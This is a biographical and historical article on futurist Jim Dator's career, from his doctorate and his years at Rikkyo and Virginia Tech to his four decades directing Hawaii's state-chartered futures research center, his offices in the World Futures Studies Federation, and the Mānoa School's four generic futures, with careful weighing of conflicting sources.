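# Jim Dator's Career: From Rikkyo and Virginia Tech to Hawaii's Futures Center

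## Dator's own account of his path from Tokyo to Virginia Tech

James Allen (Jim) Dator, born in 1933, is an American political scientist who helped make futures studies a university subject. Futures studies is the study of how people picture the future and the different futures that could follow from the present. He taught at Rikkyo University in Tokyo and then at Virginia Tech, moved to the University of Hawaii in 1969, and directed a state-chartered futures center there for four decades.

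The sources for Dator's career are his own recollections, Hawaii's laws and official reports, what colleagues and former students have written about him, and his publications. For the years before Hawaii, the main source is his recollections, most of which he gave thirty years or more after the events.

In *What Futures Studies Is, and Is Not*, a short statement from 1995 that he later revised, Dator rejected the common view that futurists predict things. He argued that "the future" does not exist, so nobody can observe or predict it. But people hold ideas about it now, which he calls images of the future, and scholars can study these much as they study other beliefs. One person may hold several conflicting images, different groups hold different ones, and people act on them in the present. He concludes that futures studies has two tasks. The first is to work out the main alternative futures,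 which means considering several different futures side by side instead of making one forecast. The second, which he ranks higher, is to help people invent a future they would prefer, try to bring it about, and change their minds about it along the way.

That is also why the field's name is plural. If the choices people make now can lead to different outcomes, there is no single future to study. In *Learnings From Futures Studies*, Inayatullah (2013), a former student of Dator's, recalled Dator's stories of long arguments with socialist futurists who held that there was only one. In a tribute in the same journal issue, the Italian futurist Eleonora Barbieri Masini, an old friend of Dator's, wrote that she thought he was the first scholar in the field to spread the plural widely.

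In *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, Dator (2009) distinguished his approach from most "scenario planning". According to Inayatullah, the difference is that corporate scenarios often start from the few uncertainties that matter to a strategy, while Dator also wanted to consider absurd and disturbing possibilities.

Dator gave these definitions after decades of teaching, and he may not have held them all in the 1960s. "Future studies don't predict -- anymore," he told a Honolulu newspaper in 1999, adding that many in the field had a background in social engineering. He has also described futures studies as a late product of positivism, begun when people still believed that a science could predict and control the future.

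### A doctorate on church government

Dator earned a bachelor's degree in history and philosophy from Stetson University in Florida, a master's in political science from the University of Pennsylvania, and a doctorate in political science from American University in Washington, DC, in 1959. He later studied Japanese, linguistics and quantitative methods.

In his dissertation, Dator examined who holds final authority in the Episcopal Church, the American branch of Anglicanism. The church consists of dioceses, each under a bishop, and a national legislature called the General Convention. The system is confederal if the dioceses are sovereign, federal if they and the center each have powers of their own, and unitary if the center holds all the power and delegates some of it. In notes from 2004, which appear in Episcopal Café's *Episcopal Church is not divisible*, Dator explained that he chose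 the topic because he had read many conflicting statements on it and wanted to know the answer. He was also interested in "private governance", the way organizations other than states govern themselves.

He first defined the three terms, because earlier disputants had used them loosely, and then compared the church's constitution, amendment process, voting rules and courts with each definition. He found no division of powers in the constitution of 1789, although its framers had both the Articles of Confederation and the United States Constitution as models. He concluded that the church is unitary in structure but highly decentralized, and that a diocese cannot leave without the General Convention's permission. Half a century later, several dioceses voted to leave anyway, and *Many Parts, One Body* (Dator and Nunley, 2010) updated his research for general readers.

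### Six years at Rikkyo

From 1960 to 1966 Dator taught in the College of Law and Politics at Rikkyo, a private university that American Episcopal missionaries founded. The fullest explanation of why he went and how his stay affected his thinking comes from *Back To The Future* (Burlingame, 1999), a *Honolulu Star-Bulletin* interview written up more than thirty years after he left Tokyo.

Dator said he went to Japan to find out how the country had modernized so quickly and how its values, technology and culture were related. He arrived believing that the United States led the world, and was shocked because he thought Japan was "about 200 years ahead" of other cultures in almost every matter of social flexibility. He looked back at where the Japanese had come from and began to wonder what came next. He said that was when he started to think seriously about the study of the future.

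The last step is less obvious than he made it sound. Many people at the time assumed that modernizing countries were following the same path as the United States, so America's present showed what their future would be. Once Dator judged Japan to be ahead, the Japanese had no other country to look to for their own future. This is a reconstruction, but it fits what he said. Calling one country 200 years ahead of another still assumes that both are following a single path, an assumption he later abandoned when he insisted on many futures.

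Dator's publications from the time allow a partial check on his account. *The life history and attitudes of Japanese High Court judges* (Dator, 1967), which came out of his years in Japan, appeared in an American political science journal. He gave more attention to the Soka Gakkai, a lay Buddhist movement that had grown from about a thousand members just after the war to 5.5 million households by 1965. In *The Soka Gakkai*, an article from that year, he asked why the movement had flourished when hundreds of other religious groups had not, and why it had done so well in politics.

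Dator discussed the ordinary member before doctrine. He wrote that people may join organizations for reasons that have little to do with the official purpose, as when an English workingman joins a Socialist club for its cheaper beer. He saw conflicting needs for order and freedom beneath such reasons, and thought the need for order had to be met first. When a society's old structures collapse, people look for new ones, and small groups that meet face to face serve them best. Defeat and occupation had broken up many Japanese structures, but an old preference for consensus decisions had survived. The Soka Gakkai suited people in that position. Its smallest unit, the *kumi*, had ten to fifteen members and split in two when it grew too large, so a person could belong to a mass movement without feeling lost in it. Dator saw the same care for group feeling at a Honda motorcycle plant, where the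 manager credited the workers' high productivity to the company founder's written principles, which hung on the reception room wall.

The movement's political success came more from tactics. It ran candidates only where they were likely to win, started with local offices, and campaigned only on schools, roads, water and prices while the larger parties fought over ideology. Its party, the Kōmeitō, won 13.5 percent of the vote in the upper house election of July 1965.

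In February 1965 Dator also polled 1,000 Tokyo voters himself, and an overwhelming majority agreed that the Soka Gakkai was a dangerous religious organization. He took this to mean that its growth had a limit, though he thought it could probably double in size before reaching it. He wrote that it might either soften into a group with broad appeal, as it seemed tentatively to be doing, or hold to its teaching that false belief causes all misfortune. In the second case, he thought, a Soka Gakkai in power would find it hard not to turn on unbelievers and then, when misfortune continued, on its own members. Dator published the article in *Contemporary Religions in Japan* and followed it with a book, *Sōka Gakkai, Builders of the Third Civilization* (1969), which covered both American and Japanese members.

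The article is political sociology. In hindsight, its two roads, each with signs to watch for, look much like alternative futures, but its focus on how a private organization holds together continues Dator's dissertation at least as much as it anticipates his futures work.

The 1965 article supports Dator's 1999 account of his research question, since it is about values and institutions in a rapidly changing society. The admiring picture of Japan is harder to find in it. Dator wrote that Japanese groups put order, certainty and continuity above individual freedom, and that many people in the cities were isolated and adrift. He also thought that Japan had replaced many of its structures while keeping its basic values. That is a kind of flexibility, so the article can be reconciled with his later view, but he did not draw that conclusion at the time. He had drawn it by the early 1990s. The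 Hawaii Research Center for Futures Studies' *Publications* page lists a 1992 paper of his whose title asks whether one can see the United States of 2230 in the Japan of its own day. The comparison was therefore at least seven years old when he gave it to the newspaper, and it may have become more definite with retelling.

### The course at Virginia Tech

According to Burlingame, Dator was already considering how to teach the subject while he was in Tokyo. He went on to teach it in the political science department at Virginia Polytechnic Institute in Blacksburg, now usually called Virginia Tech. He had no textbook or ready collection of readings. In his 2005 memoir, *The WFSF and I*, Dator described a long search through the library for books and articles that seemed "somehow" to deal with the future, which he sorted by category into a large bibliography. David Greene of Archigram, a British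 group of experimental architects, was also at Virginia Tech. Dator thought Greene had persuaded him to send the list to the World Future Society, a new American association based in Washington, which published it as a supplement to its *Bulletin* in April 1969.

The bibliography is the best evidence of what the course contained, because Dator's recollections of Virginia cover the reading but not the lectures or assignments. They also show how scattered the material was. Decades later he still complained that libraries had never given futures studies its own section, which he thought was one reason the field had not fully taken off.

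Dator was already a member of the World Future Society when its magazine, *The Futurist*, printed his first article there, "Valuelessness and the Plastic Personality", in 1967. The title suggests that he had brought his interest in values and social change back from Tokyo. The journal *Futures* reprinted the article thirty years later with several responses, two of them by his former students Christopher Jones and Jordi Serra.

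The claim that the Virginia course came first goes back to Dator's 1998 essay "The Future Lies Behind! Thirty Years of Teaching Futures Studies", which introduced a special issue of *American Behavioral Scientist*. The Yale sociologist Wendell Bell quoted it at some length in *The Man Who Beats the Drum for Futures Studies* (2013). In the essay, Dator said that he had "more or less 'invented' futures studies" in Tokyo, putting the verb in quotation marks himself. He can only have meant that he worked the subject out for himself, because others were working on it too. *Futures Timeline*, a chronology in the research repository of OCAD University in Toronto, lists under 1960 alone both the American strategist Herman Kahn's first use of scenarios in the field and the French writer Bertrand de Jouvenel's coining of the word "futuribles" for possible futures.

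The essay was more exact about Virginia Tech. By Bell's account, the course there may have been the first undergraduate course on the future to go through the normal channels of faculty and administrative approval. The words "may have been" are outside Bell's quotation marks, so the caution could be his or Dator's. Later profiles tend to drop the qualifiers and credit Dator with the first futures course.

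Stated that briefly, the claim is probably wrong. Alvin Toffler, the journalist who later wrote the bestseller *Future Shock*, taught a futures course at the New School for Social Research in New York in 1966. *Futures Timeline* lists Toffler's as the first futures studies course and Dator's, under the same year, as among the first at college level. If Dator did not begin until 1967, Toffler clearly taught his course first.

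The longer version of Dator's claim holds up better against the New School course. The New School was known for adult classes, often taught by people from outside academic life, so a journalist's course there may not have been for undergraduates or gone through a faculty committee. Even so, the claim should stay at "may have been" the first, because Dator could not know about every course that other instructors in the country had added to college catalogs by then.

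An early start also mattered less than the dispute might suggest. In the same 1998 essay, Dator wrote that readers who were not futurists themselves had never taken a course in futures studies or met anyone who taught it at a university, and probably associated it with astrology or with popular authors such as Toffler.

The starting date is also uncertain, and much of the uncertainty comes from Dator himself. Bell, drawing on the 1998 essay, has him at Virginia Tech from 1967. Burlingame reported that he refined the curriculum there for three years before he left for Hawaii in 1969, which points to 1966. In his 2005 memoir, Dator wrote "1966 or '67". The dates may not conflict. Dator left Rikkyo in 1966, and a fairly safe guess is that he arrived in Blacksburg that autumn and needed some months for the library search and for the approval on which his claim depends. A first class in 1967 would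 then fit every version except the timeline's, and three academic years in Virginia would still bring him to 1969.

Dator's recollections are most useful for what only he could know, such as why he went to Japan and what surprised him there. They are also fairly reliable on the order of events, because the publications of 1965, 1967 and 1969 fit the sequence he describes. They are less reliable on exact years and places. For example, the 2005 memoir places a 1967 conference, which he did not attend, in Stockholm, while *Futures Timeline* places it in Oslo. Better evidence should exist for the year of the Virginia course. If the course went through the normal channels, it should have left committee minutes and a catalog entry at Virginia Tech, either of which would establish the year.

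## The Hawaii center in laws and official reports

Dator moved to Honolulu in 1969 to teach political science at the University of Hawaii and to be what Burlingame called "cheerleader and coach" of Hawaii 2000, a public exercise in planning for life in the state in 2000.

The idea came from George Chaplin, a newspaper editor who had agreed to speak to the Hawaii Economic Association in late 1967 and found his topic in an article about an American Academy of Arts and Sciences group led by the sociologist Daniel Bell. The group wanted to trace the later consequences of present policies early enough for society to have a choice about them. Chaplin thought Hawaii would be a good place to try this because it was small, isolated and ethnically mixed, and had recently become a state. His talk led to meetings with the attorney Alvin Shim, the leaders of both houses of the legislature and Governor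 John Burns.

The legislature provided some money, and on June 30, 1969, Burns created the Governor's Conference on the Year 2000 by executive order, with Chaplin as chair of its advisory committee. Over the next year, ten task forces studied different parts of Hawaii's future, smaller conferences met, newspapers ran editorials, and high-school students led workshops. The final conference took place in August 1970.

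The task forces and workshops included legislators, planners, students and ordinary residents as well as scholars. Futurists call this anticipatory democracy, which means involving citizens in thinking about and choosing long-term futures. It suits the task Dator later ranked highest, helping people to invent a future. Planners can map possible futures by themselves, but they need the public to say which one it prefers.

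Thirty years later, Dator told Burlingame that the sessions were, as an exercise, "still the best any community has ever done". But he thought they could also be seen as a failure, because the oil crisis of 1973 had ended innovation in local government and Hawaii had never recovered. He and his colleagues had expected the public to care about pollution and ecology, but by 1999 people seemed to care almost entirely about the economy. They had been right about the spread of information technology, but Hawaii had not become the hub for it that they had hoped.

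Dator had helped run the exercise, so his praise is not a neutral ranking, and he mentioned no other community's attempt for comparison. Burlingame also wrote that ideas from Hawaii 2000 influenced the state's legislation for years, but he did not name a law. The clearest signs of Hawaii 2000 in state law are a commission and a research center.

The Hawaii State Legislature's *Act 96* (1970) established the commission as a body of nine unpaid members appointed by the governor, and required the university to give it whatever research help it needed. Hawaii's legislature normally finishes its session in the spring, so legislators probably passed the law before the August conference and not in response to it. Burlingame dated the commission to 1971, which may be the year it started work.

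### Act 178

The Hawaii State Legislature's *Act 178* (1971), which took effect on May 31, 1971, created a "Hawaii research center for futures study" and assigned it to the university for administrative purposes. The center was to serve as a research arm for the Commission on the Year 2000, a proposed commission on population stabilization, and other public agencies. It was also to encourage invention and experimentation in futures study, planning and design, and to keep an inventory of studies that applied to the state and of the people and groups doing such work.

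The legislators described a more modest role than "research arm" suggests, closer to a broker's than a research institute's. An agency could ask the center to help find experts and work out the scope and contract of a study, but the agency would pay for the study and make the final decisions.

The legislature appropriated $10,000 for the center, about $80,000 today, and specified that the director "need not be full-time", depending on the number of requests. The director could also accept money from other government and private sources, which became very important later. Before January 1 each year, the director had to send the governor and the legislature a report on the center's operations, with recommendations.

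The center later described this mandate more broadly. In the Hawai‘i Research Center for Futures Studies' *Activities for the year 2003*, its staff wrote that the legislature had set it up to do futures research for public and private groups in Hawaii, the region and the world. Act 178 lists only public agencies as clients and does not mention the region or the world, though the duty to encourage experimentation is vague enough to cover most of what the center went on to do.

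### What later legislatures changed

The main amendment, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Act 184* (1974), updated the center's list of clients, adding the state's commission on manpower and full employment, and took the director's post out of the civil service and pay laws. It also gave the center a fourth duty, to develop or acquire models and other tools for monitoring and forecasting Hawaii's economy, society and environment over the short, medium and long term. This included designing systems to "assist and stabilize" the construction industry. The act appropriated $100,000 for the center's expenses, ten times the 1971 sum, and had the university spend it instead of the governor.

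The law's date does not fit easily with Dator's account of the oil crisis. The Arab oil embargo began in October 1973 and the law followed in June 1974, so the crisis did not immediately end the legislature's interest in the future, whatever its effect on innovation in local government.

It may have changed what legislators wanted to know, which would partly support Dator. Forecasting the building trade is very different from asking residents what kind of Hawaii they would like in thirty years. Such forecasting also fits poorly with Dator's later insistence that futures studies does not predict, although futurists with a background in social engineering may have found the task natural in 1974.

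The Hawaii State Legislature's *Act 75* (2006) reorganized all the laws on the university. For the center, this mostly meant moving its provisions from chapter 222 of the state code to chapter 304A. The act kept the sentence that establishes the center almost word for word.

By 1999, the center's statute no longer named its original clients, including the Commission on the Year 2000. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Duties of the center*, as it stood in that year's code, lists only the workforce development council by name and refers generally to other public agencies.

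### Whether Dator was the founder

Legally, the legislature founded the center, and the center's own reports from Dator's time as director credit the legislature, though writers on Dator often call him the founder. The legislators named no director in Act 178 and did not specify who should appoint one. The law began as Senate bill S.B. 1288, but its printed text does not show who introduced or requested the bill.

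Dator is an obvious candidate because he was a futurist at the university the center would belong to, and he had just spent about a year on the exercise that gave the center its first client. But Chaplin, Shim and the legislative leaders had been discussing Hawaii's future since before Dator arrived, and any of them could have made the proposal.

The date of his appointment is also unclear, since sources give 1970, 1971 and 1972. It cannot have been 1970, because the center did not yet exist, and whoever first gave that year may have confused the center with the commission. Late 1971 is possible, and so is 1972 if the university took some months to fill what might have been a part-time job. The director's first annual report was due before January 1, 1972, and a surviving copy would probably settle the date. Until one is found, "founding director" is safer than "founder", though even the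 safer term assumes that nobody held the post before him.

### The center in its own reports

The annual reports are the best record of what the center did with its mandate, but the center wrote them itself, for the people who controlled the state budget. They are good evidence of how busy its members were and much weaker evidence that anyone acted on their work.

The center sometimes appealed openly for money. The Hawai‘i Research Center for Futures Studies' *Activities for the year 2002* opens by praising the center's "impressive contributions from very limited resources". The staff repeated the sentence a year later, but added that a decade of cutbacks had taken away most of those resources, and that the center could do much more for Hawaii if the state restored its funding. Neither report gives a budget figure.

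In both years the center consisted of Dator and one research assistant, Shunichi Takekawa. For 2003 they listed a strategic planning workshop for a credit union and talks to the Mortgage Bankers Association of Hawaii, a design group at the European Space Agency, and an anthropology class.

In about 2004 the center moved from the university's Social Science Research Institute, where it had been for some thirty years, to the political science department, where Dator taught. The University of Hawai‘i's *Annual Report on the activities of the Hawai‘i Research Center* (2005) contains no complaint about cutbacks and lists thirteen "current major activities". Seven of these are proposals to clients, including Hawaii's transportation department, Royal Philips Electronics and a Cambodian political party. None of the seven appears among the funded projects in the University of Hawai‘i's *Annual Report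 on The Hawai‘i Research Center for Futures Studies* (2006). Some may have been funded later, but counting all thirteen entries as work done would badly overestimate the center's output.

The list of funded projects for 2006 is shorter and more convincing. For the Korean government, the center surveyed new technology and reported on families in countries with declining fertility. In Hawaii, it ran workshops for the university's school of travel industry management and, for the Hawaii Uninsured Project, an exercise on four contrasting futures.

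Korea had become an important source of work. An official from its culture ministry had been at the center since October 2004, studying how to develop Korea's popular culture industries. In 2012 the Samsung Press Foundation sponsored a three-week workshop for Korean journalists. The 1971 clause on outside funds allowed a state center to support itself this way.

As this work grew, the center went from two research assistants in 2006 to four in 2008 and ten in 2010. The University of Hawai‘i's *Annual Report on Operations of the Hawai‘i Research Center for Future Studies* (2013), which covers 2012, lists three faculty associates and fifteen graduate associates, many of them from the department's graduate program in alternative futures. These counts may include people the center did not pay. In 2012 its earnings helped support nine graduate students and provided extra pay for six faculty members.

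Although Dator insisted on the plural "futures", the title on the university's cover page for that last report still referred to the center as one for "Future Studies". The center's own first page used the plural.

### Courts, islands and Hawaii 2050

The center's longest-running work was with courts. It began in the 1970s with William Richardson, the chief justice of Hawaii, and Lester Cingcade, the court administrator. The center worked with the Institute for Alternative Futures, a consulting firm in Alexandria, Virginia, to develop what it called judicial foresight, the use of futures studies in deciding how to run a court system. By 2002 the center had worked directly with ten state judiciaries outside Hawaii, and with the federal judiciary and bar associations.

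One of the ten was Virginia's. From 1994 the center carried out an "environmental scan" for the state's judiciary about every two years, searching for early signs of change that could affect it. Such scans can be useful to courts because a new courthouse may stand for half a century, and changes in technology or family life can alter the cases heard there.

The State Justice Institute, a federal agency that funds improvements in state courts, made "Futures and the Courts" one of its main funding categories in the 1990s. The center wrote in its reports that the agency did so specifically because of work by the center and the Institute for Alternative Futures. If that is right, the two organizations changed how a federal agency spent its money, but confirming it would require the agency's own records. Virginia's repeated scans show a more modest influence but may be better evidence, since a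 court system that commissions the same work for a decade presumably finds it useful.

In its reports for 2002, 2003 and 2005, the center mentioned joint projects on global change and environmental management "throughout the Pacific Island region", but gave no project titles, partners or results. In late 2012, Dator joined a team of university researchers who wanted to study how recent migrants from Micronesia had fared with health and education services in Hawaii. They hoped to use the lessons to prepare policy for environmental refugees who might come later. This too was only a proposal when the center reported it, and the team was about to send it to the National Science Foundation.

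In December 1999, members of the center reviewed the original Hawaii 2000 exercise in a monograph for the state planning office. Hawaii's legislature later returned to the kind of exercise that had brought Dator to the state. In 2005 the center became official advisor to a legislative caucus on sustainability to 2050, and in October Dator spoke at the first meeting of the related task force about the path from Hawaii 2000 to the new project. In November the task force heard a presentation on what it could learn from the commission on the future of Virginia's courts. The center was paid for its part in the public kickoff of Hawaii 2050 in August 2006.

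### From Dator to Jairus Grove

The January 2013 report still lists Dator as director, so he had held the post for about four decades. The University of Hawai‘i's *Annual Report on Operations of the Hawai‘i Research Center for Futures Studies* (2016) lists Jairus Grove as director and Dator as "emeritus director", so the handover took place between January 2013 and November 2016. The university's website doesn't narrow this down, because one of its pages on the center still lists Dator as director.

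According to his profile on the center's website, Grove coached college debate before earning a doctorate in international relations at Johns Hopkins University, and he joined the Mānoa political science faculty in 2011. He studies the ecology and future of war. How the university chose him as director is unclear. Act 178 contains no procedure for appointing one, but he already belonged to the department that ran the center.

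Under Grove the center did more work on security. In 2016 it hosted a US Army strategy group that was preparing a forecast for 2030 to 2050, and West Point asked it to help develop a futures curriculum. Grove was also a co-investigator on a University of Sydney quantum computing project that had won a $390,000 Carnegie grant. The center continued its local work, including town hall meetings on employment that aired on Hawaii's public radio.

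The reports became less dependable for a time. The report for 2016 includes a list of Dator's talks from 2014, and the University of Hawai‘i's report of December 2018 still has the heading "Activities for the year 2015-2016". Dates taken from these reports are best checked against other sources.

The reports later included more recommendations, which the 1971 law requires. The center's reports for 2002, 2003 and 2005 contain hardly any, apart from the request for funds, but the University of Hawai‘i's report of November 2021 has several pages of them. Grove's center urged the state to plan for disruptions to food, water, energy and sewage treatment within five to ten years, whereas existing plans looked twenty or thirty years ahead. It also advised Hawaii to prepare both for a failure to prevent global warming and for the side effects of success, such as large-scale attempts to cool the planet.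 In giving this advice, the center was considering alternative futures, even if it no longer used Dator's own scheme as a framework.

The latest report, the University of Hawai‘i's *Annual Report on Operations of the Hawai‘i Research Center for Futures Studies* (2024), covers 2023 to 2024. Grove was still director, with four faculty associates and seven graduate associates. Forty high-school students had attended the center's largest project, a summer program to prepare them for jobs in intelligence and national security. The center also ran workshops on artificial intelligence and supervised more than twenty graduate students. Its recommendations covered the environment, the economy, security and, for the first time, education.

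All the money for these activities came from clients and grants. The legislature paid the director and faculty associates only their salaries as professors, and they got no reduction in teaching for their work at the center. The state had once appropriated $100,000 for the center but now mainly received its advice. The center ended its account of its funding by saying that it would welcome state support.

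In October 2025, the University of Hawai‘i's *Reports to the 2026 Legislature* (2025) still listed the center's next report as due before January 1, with no expiry date for the requirement. As of April 2026, the university's web page of submitted documents, *2026 legislative reports*, had no report from the center, though it may have been late.

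## The World Futures Studies Federation and the Mānoa School, as colleagues and students describe them

While he ran the Hawaii center, Dator also spent ten years as an officer of the World Futures Studies Federation (WFSF), an international association of futures scholars. Its founders were mostly Europeans. Dator writes in his memoir that they had lived through two world wars and a depression, and wanted a place where people from both sides of the Cold War could compare the futures they hoped for. They also wanted a counterweight to the World Future Society, the American association that had published Dator's bibliography. The federation was meant to put futurists in touch with one another and leave the research to them, so that it never became attached to one future.

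The World Futures Studies Federation is a small organization. In *A Brief History of the World Futures Studies Federation*, Caldwell and Nelson (2008) counted about 200 individual members, 54 fellows and 11 institutions, with no paid staff. In Dator's time UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, usually gave $10,000 to $30,000 for an event, and local hosts and volunteers did the rest.

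### Bucharest, Frascati and the letter "s"

Dator met Eleonora Masini at a futures conference in Kyoto in 1970. Both were in Bucharest two years later when futurists decided to found the World Futures Studies Federation, a decision van Steenbergen (2005) also recalls in *The First Fifteen Years*. Dator was in the group that met every day in a small room to draft a constitution.

By Dator's account, a Soviet delegate sat in the corner through all these meetings, smoking and saying nothing. When the drafters presented their text on the last day, he ran to the stage and demanded that they take the "s" out of "Futures". He told them, "There is only one future: Ours," and said no socialist country would join otherwise. The drafters removed the letter, but Dator thinks it returned unofficially by the mid-1980s at the latest.

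Dator published this version more than thirty years afterwards, and he describes the delegate as a Communist from "Central Casting", so he had probably polished the story. But he did not invent it late in life, since Inayatullah (2005), in *Sweet memories of the Future*, remembers hearing about the quarrel in Dator's undergraduate class in the late 1970s. Masini, who was also in Bucharest, remembered the evening in a beautiful garden when the group made its decision. Masini (2005), in *Origins of the World Futures Studies Federation*, does not mention a quarrel over the name, though in her later tribute she credited Dator with helping to make the name plural.

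The federation was legally established in Paris on May 26, 1973. WFSF's *History* lists nine founding members at that meeting, and Dator is not one of them. He did help write the constitution, which is a good reason to call him a founder in a loose sense.

That September, Masini organized a conference at Frascati, near Rome. Dator brought videos from Hawaii and joined a group on communication with Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist. He later liked to tell his students, quoting McLuhan, that we shape our tools and then our tools shape us. Pope Paul VI received the participants. Dator remembers a gentle lecture on eschatology, the Church's teaching about the end of things, and that the Communists from Eastern Europe then rushed forward for a blessing.

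Participants describe the conference building differently. Masini calls it a convent that had become a hotel, Dator a magnificent villa, and the Egyptian futurist Samir Ghabbour the Papal Palace. Dator also places the conference before the federation's legal founding, but it took place about four months afterward. He may have been thinking of the first general assembly, which met in Paris in March 1974.

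From 1975 Dator went every April to Dubrovnik, in what was then Yugoslavia, for a futures course at the Inter-University Centre. The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung had started it, and Masini and Dator were both among its directors at various times. Most of the students were young people from Eastern and Western Europe, who otherwise had few chances to study together. Dator wrote that the courses profoundly influenced his thinking. They continued until war broke out in Yugoslavia, and the federation later held similar ones in Andorra, Romania and Bangkok.

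### When Dator held office

His colleagues give different dates for his two offices. Bell lists him as secretary-general from 1983 to 1990 and president from 1990 to 1993. In her 2013 tribute, Masini says he became secretary-general in Stockholm in 1982 and president in Beijing in 1988. In *Surfing Dator's Tsunamis of Change* (2013), his former student Christopher Jones puts the start at 1984.

The dates for Dator's first post, secretary-general, are easy to reconcile. After the Stockholm conference of 1982, the Swedish secretary-general, Göran Bäckstrand, announced that he would not continue, and Dator agreed to succeed him. Dator says he took over on July 1, 1983, and WFSF's *Presidents (1973-2025)* has the same year. Jones may have been thinking of the new office space in Honolulu, which he mentions in his next sentence.

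The presidency is harder to date because Dator wrote that the Beijing assembly elected him. Masini's fuller account from 2005 probably explains why. She wrote that the assembly was "turbulent" and decided to propose him as president at the next world conference, which elected him in Budapest in May 1990. So the contest may well have been decided in Beijing, and her tribute, written eight years later, shortens the story. The federation's list also has him as president from 1990, which supports Bell, unless Bell took his dates from Dator's CV or from the federation. The list isn't perfect either, since it starts Masini's presidency in 1981, while she dates her election to January 1980.

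### Running the federation

For seven years the federation's president was in Rome and Dator, its secretary-general, was in Honolulu. On Mondays they faxed each other lists of what they needed to discuss, and Dator had to go to the only office downtown that could send faxes abroad. On Sundays he called and they went through the list.

The Beijing conference took four years to arrange. Qin Linzheng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had proposed it in Costa Rica in 1984, and both officers traveled to China repeatedly. Communications were so poor that Masini's son, who worked at the Italian embassy, relayed faxes for them. In September 1988, about 200 foreigners attended, along with roughly twice as many Chinese, some of whom had spent days on a train.

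On one visit, Dator lectured in an unheated hall at Beijing University in January and asked the audience which image was closest to their own idea of the future: a roller coaster, a river, an ocean or a game of chance. He took the images from a book by Draper Kaufman. People who choose the roller coaster or the game of chance supposedly think they have no control, those who choose the river think history has a direction but they can steer a little, and those who choose the ocean think much is up to them. The audience overwhelmingly chose the river. Someone explained to him afterwards that Marxism had taught them to see a single stream, but that all rivers flow to the sea. One show of hands proves little about China, but it is a simple example of what Dator meant by studying images of the future.

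Nine months after the conference, the army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square. By the time the federation met in Budapest in 1990, communism was collapsing in Eastern Europe, faster than any of the futurists there had expected. Dator told them that the futurist's curse is "May your dreams come true," and that they had failed to ask what would come after the change they had hoped for.

The federation itself was not much of a model of anticipatory democracy, since its executive council in effect chose its own new members and the general assembly approved them. Dator explained that the founders had wanted a body that represented the world's variety of views, which open elections might not have produced. For the same reason, he tried to discourage older white American men from joining. Members argued for years about how the council was chosen, and at Turku, Finland, in 1993 they agreed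 on a process that led to elections. At the same meeting, Dator was greatly relieved to hand the presidency to Pentti Malaska of Finland.

### The graduate program

Much of the testimony about Dator as a teacher comes from a festschrift, a collection of essays honoring a scholar, compiled by Jones and another former student, Wendy Schultz, for the *Journal of Futures Studies* in December 2013. It is good evidence of what happened in his classes, since people who studied with him decades apart describe the same habits, some of them unflattering. It is much weaker evidence of his influence. The contributors are people whose careers he helped to shape, not those who took his course and forgot about it, and they cannot know what they would have done without him. Inayatullah, for instance, is confident that training in alternative futures helps to explain why Queensland handled its floods so much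 better than Pakistan handled its own or the United States handled Hurricane Katrina. He may be right, but he does not consider the many other differences between the three governments.

Dator started a master's program in alternative futures within Hawaii's political science department. It was running by 1979, when Inayatullah applied. John Sweeney, who studied there thirty years later, complained in *Structure Matters* (2013) of a "chronic dearth" of courses. There were essentially two, Politics of the Future in the fall and The Future of Political Systems in the spring. Dator also taught a media course, where Jones learned in 1980 to draw storyboards and edit video on Betamax machines.

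After about a year of courses, students had to do an internship. This was unusual in a department where, by Inayatullah's account, many people thought taking a job outside the university meant selling out. Inayatullah interned at the Hawaii courts, where the interns studied questions such as what neuroscience might mean for prisons and whether the Hawaii judiciary could collapse. "We really did not know what we were doing," he wrote, and the courts were not sure what they wanted either. Dator did not mind, because he saw it all as an experiment.

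Jones went to the Institute for Alternative Futures, a consulting firm that Dator had helped to start and that later worked with the center on courts. Jones's first tasks included removing duplicates from a library that was overflowing from a walk-in closet, which gave him an unplanned survey of the field. He also helped write the handbook for a workshop on the future of pharmaceuticals, one of several the institute held for Congress.

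### Four generic futures

The exercise in that handbook used the best-known method of what Jones and others call the Mānoa School, after the university's main campus. SeongWon Park (2013) writes in *Exploring the Possibility of East Asian Futures Studies* that Dator collected as many images of the future as he could find and concluded that nearly all of them fit into four families.

In continued growth, which is the usual official view of the future, the economy keeps expanding. In collapse, it fails, whether from exhausted resources, war, moral decay or a meteor. In a disciplined society, people organize life around a set of overriding values, which they may consider natural, traditional or God-given, and accept limits to uphold them. In transformation, technology or a spiritual change alters human life so much that present institutions no longer make sense.

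These are types of story, and Dator does not rank them by probability. Park learned from him that no future is more or less likely than another. Dator said that all the cards are wild, in answer to futurists who set aside a few improbable surprises as "wild cards".

In the pharmaceutical workshop, participants had to imagine society, and the drug industry within it, in each of the four futures. Futurists call this incasting. The organizers supply the outline of a future, and the participants deduce what some part of life would be like in it. Jones does not record their answers, but the exercise could work with a single question, such as who decides which medicines people get. Under continued growth, companies and insurers might still decide, with more drugs sold to more and older customers. After a collapse, a local pharmacist might have to decide who gets the last antibiotics. A disciplined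 society might have a public board that allows only the medicines it considers necessary and puts most of its effort into prevention. In a transformed society, people might have redesigned their bodies so that hardly anyone needs medicine. A company that had planned only for growth would find that it was unprepared for the other three futures.

Jordi Serra, a Catalan futurist who studied under Dator, argues in *Being a Datorling* (2013) that incasting makes people consider alternative futures but gives no clue to how feasible any of them is. A company that used the exercise would therefore not learn which future to worry about most. Serra thinks that the Mānoa School is strong on concepts but weak on methods, and that Hawaii may not be the first choice for someone who wants to become a consultant. Dator could reply that ranking futures by likelihood is a kind of prediction, which he rejects.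 But a client with a limited budget has to rank them somehow, and will do so privately if the futurist refuses to help.

The scheme wasn't entirely his own either. Jones notes that SRI International, a Californian research institute, had developed similar ways of sorting futures.

The School of International Futures, a British training organization that ran a retreat with the center, describes the sequence of a full workshop on its website. Participants first look at the past, the present, and the trends and emerging issues that may shape what comes next. They then spend time in the four futures before describing the future they would prefer, twenty to fifty years ahead, and working out how to move toward it. The order matters because people who begin with their preferences tend to describe a tidier version of the present.

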